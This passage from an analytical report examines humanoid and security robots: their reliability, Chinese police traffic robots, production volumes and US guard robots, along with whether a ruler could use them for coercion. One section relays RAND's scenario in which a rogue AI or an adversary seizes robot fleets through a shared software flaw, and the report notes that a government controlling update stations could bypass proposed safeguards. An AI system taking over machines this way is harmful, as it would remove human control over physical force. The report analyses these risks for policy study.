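| Digit | Customer sites | 65,000+ robot-hours | 100,000+ totes for GXO in 2025 | Leg fault on a few robots |
| Figure 02 | BMW plant | 1,250+ robot-hours | 90,000+ parts | Forearm failed most often |
| Figure 03 | Livestreamed conveyor belt | 200 hours, robots in rotation | 249,560 packages | Some misplaced packages |
| Xiaomi humanoids | Car factory | 8-hour shift | Undisclosed | None |
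| AGIBOT humanoids | Convenience store | 24-hour shift | 1,730 tasks | Two of six did not finish |

### Mean time between failures and availability

To plan how many spare robots to buy, an owner needs to know how often they break and how long repairs take. The mean time between failures is

MTBF = hours in service / number of failures

If MTTR is the mean time to repair, then availability, the share of time a machine is in working order, is

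*A* = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

An early Digit shows how much repair time matters. *Do robots get tired of working, too?* (Swann, 2023) reports that a prototype fell a few times during a several-day trade show in 2023. NDTV reports that the robot worked for about 20 hours and that Agility claimed a 99% success rate. If it fell three times, its mean time between failures (MTBF) was under seven hours. Its availability would have been 98% if someone nearby had got it working again within ten minutes of each fall, but 12% if each fall had meant two days in a workshop.

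A run without failures gives only a minimum for the MTBF. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, the chance of having none in *t* hours is

*P* = *e*^(−*t*/MTBF)

A robot with an MTBF of 67 hours would therefore have a 5% chance of running for 200 hours without a breakdown. Figure AI's run is good evidence that the MTBF at this task is above 67 hours, but that is less than three days of continuous work. The true figure could be much higher, but only a longer run or a larger fleet could show that.

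Repairs increase the number of robots each post needs. If heat and charging limit a robot to working half the time, and it is in working order 90% of the time, it is available for duty 45% of the time. A thousand permanent posts would then need about 2,200 robots.

None of the three makers appears to have published a mean time between failures or an availability figure for its working humanoids. Agility gives total hours, and Figure AI gives hours and parts, but neither gives a count of failures or human interventions, so a buyer cannot tell how often the robots broke down over the reported 65,000 hours. It is also unclear how the hours were divided among the robots and how long repairs took.

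According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit's safety controller meets a standard that puts the chance of a dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. This rating applies to functions such as the emergency stop, not to the whole robot, so it doesn't indicate how often a leg might fail.

### From a fenced cell to a hostile street

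In a factory, the robot's owner controls its surroundings. The floor is flat, the parts have known weights and the robot can pause when it gets hot. GXO's totes weigh between two and four kilograms. Digit's rated limit is 35 pounds (16 kilograms), less than a quarter of the weight of the typical man who resisted arrest in the California logs. If the robot gets stuck, a technician can reset it without coming under attack.

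The enclosures that keep workers away from Digit also protect the robot from people. Agility plans to replace them by making its robots slow down or stop when someone gets too close. Protesters could then slow or stop a robot by surrounding it. An owner could disable this safety feature, but the robot's safety record with the feature on would then be poor evidence of how it would behave in a crowd.

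Deliberate damage could easily outweigh ordinary wear. If wear and attacks cause failures independently, their rates add:

1/MTBF = 1/MTBF(wear) + 1/MTBF(attack)

If a robot would run for 1,000 hours between faults in a factory, but a crowd disables it once every ten hours, its combined mean time between failures is 9.9 hours. Doubling its factory reliability to 2,000 hours would raise this only to 9.95. An attacker who knows a robot's weakness also doesn't need much force. Protesters could deliberately put rubbish bins in a robot's way, like the full one the AGIBOT humanoid met by chance.

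Rest periods are also a bigger problem in a crowd. At a quiet gate, two or three G1s could take turns. If a hundred held a police line for three hours, only 33 to 60 could work at any moment, even under the light loads used in Knuhtsen's estimate. The others would have to leave the line to cool down, and people pushing against the robots would shorten the working periods.

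## Police robots on Chinese streets

A robot directing traffic avoids most of the problems that would stop it from holding a police line. It stands on level ground, moves its arms and speaks, and people rarely push it. Chinese police have assigned many of their first humanoids to this work. The best-documented group is in the eastern city of Hangzhou.

### Hangzhou's T2 on wheels

On 1 May 2026, fifteen robots went on duty around West Lake and in the main shopping districts of Hangzhou. The robot, the T2, comes from a local company, SUPCON Information. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on four wheels. It wears a police cap and a reflective vest to make it look like an officer. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, its cameras and radar detect riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles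 over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red. Its arms make the standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights. It also gives directions and can connect people with the local police in an emergency.

People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes the T2 telling a rider, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line," and asking him to reverse. He did so at once. If someone ignores three reminders, the system sends a record of the offence to a city traffic police centre.

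According to The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, SUPCON's T2 has no gun and cannot fine, stop or arrest anyone, so an officer decides what happens next. The Next Web attributes this to Chinese law, which gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. A government could change that law quickly, but the T2 would still be built for gesturing, and SUPCON does not claim that it can hold anyone who pulls away.

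The robots work under supervised autonomy. Cao Hui, who runs SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters that they move between set positions at a junction without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. SUPCON has not said how many robots each officer supervises.

### Warnings, accuracy and workload

The T2's street work counts as field service, but almost every figure about its performance comes from its maker, the police or state media. Reports of its working hours conflict. The Next Web reports eight to nine hours a day, and Cao said the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. But according to People's Daily Online, the fifteen robots had worked a total of only 647.7 hours by late June. That is about 43 hours each in eight weeks, or less than an hour a day.

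They seem to have worked more during the summer. The June total included over 25,000 warnings, or about 39 an hour, and by August SUPCON was reporting more than 170,000. At the same hourly rate, those warnings would have taken about 4,400 hours, still under three hours a day for each robot. The robots may have worked mainly at busy times. Neither total includes a count of faults or interventions, so they are little help in judging how reliably a T2 would hold a post all day.

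SUPCON says that the T2 recognises violations with more than 95% accuracy, although strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect its sensors. Even at 95% accuracy, many of its warnings could be wrong. If 1,000 riders passed, 50 of them without helmets, and the robot misjudged 5% of each group, it would warn roughly 48 riders correctly and 48 wrongly. A mistaken reminder to wear a helmet is a small nuisance, but a robot with the power to detain people would have to be wrong much less often.

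The company also says that the robots helped reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. This could be a real effect, since many people behave better when they think someone is watching, or it could reflect a police campaign or the novelty of the robots. SUPCON has not published a comparison with similar junctions that had no robot. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. According to The Next Web, nobody has published an independent audit of the robots' accuracy, and the police have not said how many recorded offences led to a penalty.

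There is even less evidence about officers' workload. Chen Sanchuan, deputy head of a local traffic squadron, told People's Daily that the robot takes over routine work and leaves officers more time for accidents and emergencies. When the reporter visited, however, Chen was directing traffic on one side of the junction while the robot worked on the other. The robot may have made a second officer unnecessary, but the police have not published staffing figures from before and after the robots arrived.

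### DR02, the legged robot

Another Hangzhou company, DEEP Robotics, tested a legged humanoid, the DR02, at several junctions in October. According to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції* (2026), the robot weighs 65 kilograms, walks at up to 1.5 metres per second, and can climb 25-centimetre steps and 20-degree slopes. The company says it works in heavy rain and at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C. All these specifications come from the company, and the October trial tested few of them.

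Wang (2026), a local reporter, watched one morning of the trial and describes it in *“你已越线，请退后”西湖景区来了人形机器人*. Police were already managing the junction at nine o'clock. Half an hour later, DEEP Robotics staff arrived with the robot crouching in a large box, and they took another half hour to set it up. An employee, Gao Xinwei, then steered it over the pedestrian crossing and back. A bystander worried that it would fall as it stepped off the kerb, but it stayed upright.

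The robot then stood in the cycle lane, where it waved people across on green, reminded riders to wear helmets and told those over the line to step back. At a tourist's request, it clapped and made a heart shape with its hands. Gao said it could navigate over crossings and around obstacles by itself, but he was controlling it on the walk that Wang describes. The morning showed that the DR02 could recognise some offences and get down one kerb with a person steering, but not how often it missed offences or gave false warnings.

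On 1 November, the DR02 appeared at the Hangzhou Marathon under the name Hangxing No. 2. The marathon had 36,000 runners, and robots worked at four points around a sports centre, according to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. The company says the robot can patrol preset routes, detect people crossing the road and cover areas that fixed cameras miss. A marathon would be a good test of these abilities because, as a company representative pointed out, it combines dense crowds with simple, repetitive tasks. But the organisers and the company published no results, so the event shows only that police were willing to use the robot near a large crowd.

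At most junctions, legs are of little use to a robot and add the risk of a fall. They would be useful if police wanted the same robot to leave the junction and follow someone up steps. Neither the October trial nor the marathon tested this.

### Shenzhen, Shanghai and other cities

Hangzhou was not the first city to try police humanoids. Police in Shenzhen patrolled with the PM01, a legged robot from the local company EngineAI, in 2025. Chengdu introduced police robots in June of that year, and the city of Wuhu put a traffic robot called R001 on the street in January 2026. More detailed accounts exist of several later deployments:

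| Place, 2026 | Robot | Work | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, from May | T2, on wheels | Directs traffic, warns offenders, gives directions | Police monitor it and review offences |
| Hangzhou, October | DR02, on legs | Street trial of similar tasks | Company operator, with police at the junction |
| Longgang, Shenzhen, March | Humanoid traffic robot | Directs traffic, whistles at offenders | No traffic police on site |
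| Shenzhen airport, September | EngineAI T800, on legs | Monitors crowd density and unusual events | Patrols with police officers |
| Shanghai, July | Two SkyEnGen humanoids | Direct traffic, remind offenders, answer questions | Assist the traffic police |

The robot in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, is the only one in the table reported to work without officers nearby. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that the authorities also want robots to help with drink-driving checks, collect evidence and do the initial work at accident scenes. Drink-driving checks would bring robots closer to coercion, because some drivers refuse them. A robot could hold out a breathalyser and record the refusal, but an officer would still have to stop the driver from leaving.

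By August, robots were also directing vehicles in Futian, another Shenzhen district, as pictured in Xinhua's *人形机器人在深圳多场景“上岗”* (2026). Shanghai has been more cautious. The city government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* calls the city's two robots auxiliary police officers and says they are expected to join regular traffic police work only in the future.

Two robots at Shenzhen's airport provide some evidence that people will do what a robot asks. They move around in front of the security checks, reminding passengers to hand over lighters and other banned items. They collect about 25 kilograms a day, according to Liang (2026), in *体验“赛博”机场！AI“全家桶”上线迎客！*. If most of the items are disposable lighters weighing about 20 grams, that is more than a thousand a day. But passengers know that human screeners a few metres further on would take the lighters anyway, so this does not show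 that people would obey a robot without human staff to enforce its requests.

### Nets, riot control and combat displays

In August 2026, several companies brought more forceful machines to the World Robot Conference, a trade fair in Beijing. The evidence for humanoids designed for riot control is weak. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* mentions them in an AI-generated summary of news reports but describes no test in which a robot held back a crowd.

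A robot dog that fires nets is better documented. People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) reports that the company NEXWISE demonstrated the launcher, which uses electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder. The company says the launcher has a range of five to ten metres and that one version can fire two nets in succession. In the intended procedure, the robot dog identifies the target, a person controls the launcher remotely, and officers at the scene deal with whoever is caught.

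A net avoids one of the hardest steps in an arrest, catching a moving wrist. It also works from a distance, so the robot does not have to keep its balance while someone pulls at it. But a person running away at 5 metres per second would go from five metres away to ten in one second, which leaves the operator little time to aim. In a crowd, the net could catch a bystander. Officers would still have to untangle the suspect and put on the handcuffs. The display was staged, and the company's claim that the net restrains people safely would need tests on people who run, fall and struggle.

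State arms companies also exhibited at the fair. The China North Industries Group (NORINCO) was among the companies and institutes that displayed security robots and robot dogs. These could patrol power plants and other large industrial sites, a form of guard work that consists of observing. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China showed an 80-kilogram humanoid designed for loading missiles and other aircraft work. The company says it jogs at three kilometres per hour, which is slower than most people walk, and can handle loads of up to 15 kilograms, a fraction of the weight of a resisting adult.

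*China's humanoid robots move from demonstrations to real-world applications* (People's Daily Online, 2026) shows fights that EngineAI staged between T800 robots. By early September, the same model was patrolling Shenzhen's airport. The fights suggest that the T800 can move quickly and punch, which would make it dangerous to an unprotected person. They did not test whether it could hold someone without causing serious injury.

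In October, Unitree released a video of its H2-X humanoid shielding a person from an attack and lifting the front of a car. According to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026), the company claims a maximum running time of eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2. The video is again a staged demonstration, and the robot may not run for eight hours if it is fighting throughout. But if it can do these things outside the video, a humanoid could soon shield an officer from an attacker, which requires strength and balance but little finger dexterity.

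### The border contract at Fangchenggang

In late 2025, news outlets reported that Chinese humanoids would soon be guarding the border with Vietnam. IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* describes the plan for UBTech's Walker S2. Some robots would guide queues, direct vehicles and answer travellers' questions. Others would patrol corridors to watch the crowd and look for blocked exits, and others would check the numbers and seals on cargo containers. The robots would alert human officials if someone had to intervene.

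The reports stem from a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) in Fangchenggang, a coastal city near the border. According to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*, the money was for a centre to collect robot data and test humanoids, and for an AI education project. Deliveries were due in December 2025. The news site ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that UBTech signed the contract with the city's humanoid robotics centre and calls the border work a pilot. A month earlier, UBTech had won a 126 million yuan contract in the same region, also for a data-collection and testing centre, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025).

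Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reported in July that Walker S2 robots had entered service at a busy crossing. In October, Xinhua's *活力中国调研行丨广西防城港* (2026) showed employees collecting data at the new centre, and humanoids at the education base dancing for visitors, carrying objects and changing their own batteries. The Xinhua report does not mention border duty, but its subject is the city's AI industry, so a small trial at the crossing could still be under way. There is much stronger evidence for a training centre in Fangchenggang than for robot border guards.

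The Walker S2 would probably struggle to replace many border staff. According to MERICS, UBTech said in January 2026 that the robot was at most half as efficient as human workers. It might be better at answering questions and reading container numbers than at factory work, but a screen and a fixed camera can also do those jobs.

A far simpler machine has a better record at another Chinese border, at Erenhot on the Mongolian frontier. Six officers used to accompany each international passenger train there for five kilometres, in winter temperatures as low as −30 °C. A border officer named Zhang Junwang built a 6.5-kilogram device that clings to a carriage with an electromagnet, sends back video and carries a loudspeaker. Two of these devices, one on each side of the train, now do the officers' work, according to *国门“战友”上线！一台智能监护机器人，解锁列车执勤新模式* (2026), from the Inner Mongolian news site 正北方网.

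Zhang says that the device has accompanied more than 500 trains without a fault. A device that failed on 0.6% of trips would have about a 5% chance of completing 500 without a fault (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The count is the inventor's own, but there are figures for the number of officers before and after the device was introduced, which are missing for the humanoid deployments. Someone still has to watch the video, and officers would have to respond if a passenger jumped off. Even so, the device suggests that states can automate much of the watching without humanoids.

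### Showpieces or a future police force

Much of what the T2 does does not require a human shape. A camera and loudspeaker on a pole could spot a rider without a helmet and issue the same reminder, and the robot's gestures mostly repeat the traffic lights. The Next Web suggests that the shape also serves as publicity, since putting uniformed humanoids on a tourist promenade is a cheap way to show the public what China's robot industry can do. Companies also use the deployments to advertise. At the Beijing fair, one booth had more than 30 screens showing live pictures of robots at work in different cities, including one in traffic-police uniform, according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026). Riders might take a reminder more seriously from a uniformed figure than from a pole, but SUPCON has not published a test of this.

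The other view is that these robots are collecting data to train a future robot police force. The T2's development team collected over 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 junctions before the launch. Fifteen robots working eight hours a day would now record about 44,000 hours a year. Recordings of people weaving through traffic could help robots track people in crowds, which they still do poorly. Robots would not learn to restrain anyone from these recordings, because they contain no examples of a robot gripping a person. The data centre in Fangchenggang is more relevant to learning to use hands, although handling objects there is also very different from handcuffing someone.

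These deployments may do more to teach the police than to improve the robots. Police are learning how to dispatch a fleet, how officers should respond to its reports and how much the public will accept. SUPCON had nearly 50 traffic robots in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Larger fleets also carry the risk that a single fault could stop many machines at once. According to The Next Web, more than 100 of Baidu's robot taxis froze in traffic in Wuhan.

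Both views fit the evidence. If the robots are mainly showpieces, cities could buy hundreds more and still keep all their officers. If they are the start of a force, the first signs should be that junctions permanently lose their officers, as Longgang's may have done, and that robots handle people who refuse to cooperate. A ruler who controlled the dispatch platforms could send 200 of today's T2s to a protest to film the crowd and tell people to go home, but he would need police officers to remove anyone who stayed.

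## China's drive to mass-produce humanoids

SUPCON's plan for almost 200 traffic robots by the end of 2026 is small compared with China's total output of humanoids. Chinese companies shipped about 19,000 in the first half of the year, by the lower estimates. The government mainly wants them for industry, where the workforce is shrinking, but that many robots would also interest a ruler if they could do an enforcer's work.

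### Plans, subsidies and training centres

In 2023, China's industry ministry issued guidelines calling for mass production of humanoids by 2025. National plans now use the broader term "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, the government named it a priority in its 2025 annual work report, and the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the top new industries.

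Public money supports these plans. A national venture capital fund and three regional funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects, or give discounts to buyers of humanoids. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data collection for start-ups.

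The data centres also create demand for robots, and some of UBTech's orders come from centres such as the one in Fangchenggang. Part of the market is therefore circular, because public bodies buy robots to produce data that might later make robots useful.

MERICS notes that filling gaps in surveillance and modernising the armed forces would fit Xi Jinping's vision of AI throughout society. Many robot companies try to stay out of military work, but MERICS expects them to find it harder to avoid ties with the army or the police.

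### The November 2025 warning

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said about 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids. One of its officials warned publicly that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Companies that sell similar robots tend to compete on price, which reduces the profits they can spend on developing better ones.

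Investors still backed Chinese embodied-AI companies, which raised money 16 times in 2023 and 333 times in 2025, when the total reached 40.6 billion yuan (Chen, 2026, *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*). By late March 2026 they had completed at least 14 more rounds on the scale of a billion yuan each, according to a broker's note (Zhao, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO 获受理，量产节奏加速*). Regulators approved Unitree's stock market listing in July. Its shares went on sale at 150.80 yuan in August, peaked at 1,100 and had fallen to 666 by late October.

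Unitree, the industry leader, has not cut research so far. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that the company's third-quarter profit fell because it spent far more on embodied AI. Weaker companies are less able to do this. UBTech lost 790 million yuan in 2025, and losses at another humanoid maker, Leju, grew by 18%, according to iFeng's *宇树科技上市，具身智能开始第一次“清场”* (2026). If many makers failed, there might be nobody left to repair or update the robots they had already sold.

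### How many humanoids China makes

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that companies worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025. Chinese figures for that year are broadly consistent with this, but counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts. The highest, more than 40,000 units in the first half of the year, comes from the Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao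 (2026) warns against comparing this figure with the 14,400 reported for 2025, because neither report gave its counting method.

| Period | Area and counter | Humanoids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | World, Epoch AI | About 16,000 made | Denain and Rivière |
| 2025 | China | 12,800 made | MERICS |
| 2025 | China | About 14,400 shipped | Liao |
| First half of 2026 | World, IDC | Nearly 25,000 shipped | TechNode |
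| First half of 2026 | China, IDC | Over 19,000 shipped | TechNode |
| First half of 2026 | World, Counterpoint | Over 22,000 shipped | ChinaTechNews |
| First half of 2026 | World, Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 shipped | ChinaTechNews |
| First half of 2026 | China, an industry alliance | Over 30,000 shipped | ChinaTechNews |
| First half of 2026 | China, Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 shipped | Tao and Zhang |

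Some of the disagreement could come from counting robots at different stages. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, because some customers had not yet formally accepted theirs. But these figures differ by only about 10%, so the counters probably also disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid. The two highest figures come from Chinese industry groups, which have an interest in a large total. Even so, the lowest count for six months of 2026 is higher than Epoch's estimate for all of 2025.

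AgiBot's widely reported figure of 15,000 humanoids in June 2026 is cumulative. The company had made 5,000 about six months earlier, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Its total had reached 20,000 by September, and it shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot had expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. If it made only about 5,000 between June and September, it will probably fall far short.

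Unitree announced in August that it had built about 18,000 humanoids in total, according to iFeng's *刚刚，宇树登陆科创板* (2026). UBTech's numbers are much smaller. It sold 1,079 full-sized humanoids in 2025, although by the end of that year it could make more than 6,000 annually.

AgiBot and Unitree alone have made about 38,000 humanoids. An army battalion rarely has more than a thousand soldiers, so they could fill 38 battalions if each robot could replace a soldier. In the coup argument, a few battalions are enough, so the number of robots is no longer the main obstacle.

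### Who buys the robots

Denain and Rivière judge that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Unitree's filings strongly support this. Research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Commercial and consumer customers accounted for another 17.4%, and industry for the remaining 9%, according to Sina's *人形机器人第一股宇树科技上市后的三道必答题* (2026).

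Factory work made up less than that 9%, since between half and 70% of that share came from robots that greeted visitors and gave company tours. Uses that were clearly industrial, such as manufacturing and inspection, brought in 15.7 million yuan, enough to buy about 94 robots at Unitree's average price of 167,600 yuan.

In October 2026, Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reported that customers still used Unitree's robots mainly for shows and research, and did not yet use them in production on a large scale.

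AgiBot has better evidence of useful work. In June, eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts around the clock for six days on a working tablet production line. The company claims they distinguished good products from faulty ones with 100% success. But Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, said large-scale sales were limited mainly by the difficulty of finding more uses that made commercial sense, not by manufacturing capacity.

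The Committee of 100 argues that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use, citing the 40,000 shipments as evidence. But that figure counts every robot delivered, whether it works every day or only dances at a shop opening.

Price is part of the problem. MERICS cites a broker's calculation that a humanoid becomes worthwhile for a factory at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that the robot does as much as the worker. UBTech estimated that its own robots were half as efficient, which would lower the worthwhile price to 80,000 yuan. A ruler might pay much more for the same work, because he would be buying obedience as well as labour.

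Robot dogs have a more practical market than humanoids. Denain and Rivière attribute its growth to inspection, security and surveillance, and say the cheapest models cost about $1,600. Unitree sold 23,037 robot dogs in 2025, more than four times its humanoid sales. A state that wanted machines to observe and report could already buy robot dogs in large numbers, without waiting for humanoids to improve.

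### Bodies without enough software

Humanoids would need to do more than walk, dance and follow a remote control to work as police, however many are built. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in 2025 that the biggest obstacle to using humanoids on a large scale was that the AI models for robots were not good enough, according to Huxiu's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026).

Unitree said in its August 2026 listing notice that its robots already had learned controllers but also needed a model that could understand their surroundings, decide what to do and carry it out. It had developed general models of this kind and was testing them in places such as its own factory, but had not yet put them into its products at scale. According to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*, customers supply most of the intelligence for now, and Unitree's videos often show teleoperated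 robots.

Closing this gap is now Unitree's largest investment. It planned to spend 2.02 billion yuan from its share sale on robot models, nearly twice what it set aside for robot bodies, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Some people in the industry expect quick results, including Xiong Youjun, who runs a humanoid research centre in Beijing. He said that embodied AI was on the "eve of the ChatGPT moment", according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but rapid progress in robot hands since August makes the prediction more plausible than it was a year ago.

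Mass-producing humanoids before their software is ready may be a poor investment for a factory owner, but it would shorten a state's wait between a software breakthrough and a working force. A company needs months to build 10,000 robots but can update the software on 10,000 existing ones in a day.

### RAND's warning about software updates

Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." In their scenario, an enemy state, a criminal group or a rogue AI finds a security flaw shared by many robots in the United States and takes them over. The millions include self-driving vehicles and drones as well as household and business robots. They explicitly exclude the case of countries building robots and using them in war.

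A ruler who wanted to use his own country's robots could order the manufacturers to send out the update, so he would not need to find a security flaw. One protection RAND suggests is letting robots receive updates only through a cable at authorised charging stations. This could stop a foreign hacker, but not a government that controlled the stations.

He would still have to gather the robots. Most of Unitree's humanoids went to buyers such as laboratories and universities, which could switch them off or disconnect them from the internet. Others are abroad. A fleet that the police already owned and dispatched from a central platform would be far easier to convert.

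In July 2026 the US communications regulator stopped certifying new models of advanced robots made abroad, with some exceptions, according to Unitree's listing notice. Existing models such as the G1 can stay on sale.

### What an update cannot change

The main objection to RAND's warning is that today's humanoid bodies are unsuited to violent work. A software update cannot give a robot stronger wrists, a sense of touch, better cooling or armour. Better software might help a G1 choose the right moment to grab a suspect's arm, but the suspect could still pull free or knock it over.

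The computer inside the robot also sets a limit. A typical neural network has to read all its stored numbers from memory each time it chooses a movement, so the most choices it can make per second is

*r* = *B* / *M*

where *B* is how much data the computer can read per second and *M* is the size of the network. If a computer reads 200 gigabytes a second, it could run a 10-gigabyte network 20 times a second, but a 100-gigabyte one only twice, which is too slow to catch a moving wrist. MERICS notes that the Nvidia computers used in many Chinese robots have relatively low memory bandwidth, which is *B* in this formula. A larger computer elsewhere could do the thinking, but then the robot would depend on a radio link.

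This objection applies strongly to restraining people and containing crowds, but less to tasks that need little force, such as observing, giving instructions or searching an empty flat. Software can also make up for some hardware weaknesses. Physical Intelligence's robots did delicate work with simple grippers, and the team that raced a G1 in Beijing reduced the robot's overheating partly by training it to use less force.

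A rough calculation shows how much the bodies matter. The number of robots a ruler could have on duty at any moment is

*F* = *N* × *c* × *h* × *d*

where *N* is the number in existence, *c* is the share he can take control of, *h* is the share with suitable bodies and *d* is the share of time they can work. Suppose there are 100,000 humanoids and he can get hold of half of them. If a tenth of those have suitable bodies and can work 45% of the time, he has 2,250 on duty. If none are strong enough for the task, he has none, however good the software is.

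But *h* could rise quickly. Denain and Rivière find that production of humanoids has been doubling every six months, though they doubt that this pace reliably predicts future growth. At that pace, three quarters of all the humanoids ever made are less than a year old (1 − 2⁻² = 0.75). If manufacturers put stronger hands and better cooling in all their new humanoids, most of the world's humanoids could have them within about a year.

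## Robot guards in the United States and Singapore

Most Chinese humanoids are not yet used for regular work, but customers in the United States have been paying for simpler guard robots for about a decade. Many of those customers have stopped using them.

404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly with the nonprofit news outlet Proof News in 2026, reports at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which (62%) had ended. Proof News found them by contacting contract holders and searching news articles. The percentage is a rough guide to how often guard robots fail, because journalists are more likely to report a robot's arrival or embarrassing exit than a warehouse renewing its contract, and a short trial that ended on schedule counts the same as a cancellation. The Californian company Knightscope had the most contracts and most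 of the cancellations.

### Knightscope's K5 in New York and Ohio

Knightscope's K5 is a wheeled machine about five feet tall that weighs 400 pounds and has no arms. It detects people, reads number plates and records video. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, it also picks up signals from nearby wireless devices, which can help identify who was there. Police can download its data for two weeks, which is how long the robot keeps it.

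New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station in late 2023. The robot would work from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, spend the first two weeks mapping the station, and always have a police officer with it, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript Mayor Adams makes public safety related announcement*. Mayor Eric Adams pointed out that it cost $9 an hour to lease and took no meal breaks, as *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye* reports. But Sommerfeldt's *NYPD subway surveillance robot in storage for two months despite active contract* reports that two officers had to guard the robot against vandals.

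This arrangement cost more than an ordinary patrol. If the city paid the $9 hourly rate around the clock, six hours of patrol cost $216 a night, or $36 per hour on duty. American police officers earn about $80,000 a year, or roughly $38 an hour, so the robot and two officers would have cost about $112 an hour, compared with $76 for the officers alone.

After its two-month deployment, the K5 was kept in storage for another two months while the contract was still active. The police said it had "completed its pilot deployment", according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, and a reporter found it parked in an empty shop. The Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting* (2024) called it a "public gimmick". City leaders did not answer Proof News's questions about why they had not renewed the contract.

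Dublin, a city near Columbus, Ohio, planned a two-year trial of a K5 robot but ended it in May 2026 after less than ten months. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no crimes, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. It patrolled a car park and never prompted officers to respond to anything, according to Particle.news' *Dublin Retires Knightscope K5 ‘DubBot’ After Under a Year*. The city spent $128,080 and arranged a refund of about $60,500, for a net cost of about $67,500. A second robot never went on duty, according to Gujarat Samachar's *No fines, no arrests*.

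A robot guard may find no crime because it misses crimes, deters them or patrols where none occur. The evidence that robots deter crime is weak. In sponsored content, National Geographic (2021) reported that crime reports fell by 46% and arrests rose by 27% after police in Huntington Park, California, deployed a Knightscope robot in 2019. A housing complex in Las Vegas dropped off the local police's list of the ten places with the most emergency calls after it got a robot, but a police spokesman said, "I cannot say it was due to the robot," according to *Autonomous security robots roaming the streets*.

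Before-and-after comparisons tend to make any new measure look more effective than it is. Owners usually hire a guard after an especially bad period, and crime often falls after such periods even without one. A fair test would randomly assign robots to some of a group of similar car parks, then compare crime in those with and without robots.

### Spot at barricades

Police send Boston Dynamics' Spot, a robot dog, into buildings where someone may be waiting with a gun, because it can climb stairs and, with an optional arm, open doors. An officer steers it with a handheld controller while watching video from its cameras, and the robot's software places its feet and keeps it balanced.

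New York's police leased a Spot and used it in early 2021 to check a Bronx flat after a reported home invasion. They found nobody inside. The department ended the lease that year after a public outcry. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was among the critics, calling the robots "surveillance ground drones". Two years later, under a new mayor, the police bought two Spots for $750,000 and within days sent one into a collapsed parking garage that was too unstable for firefighters.

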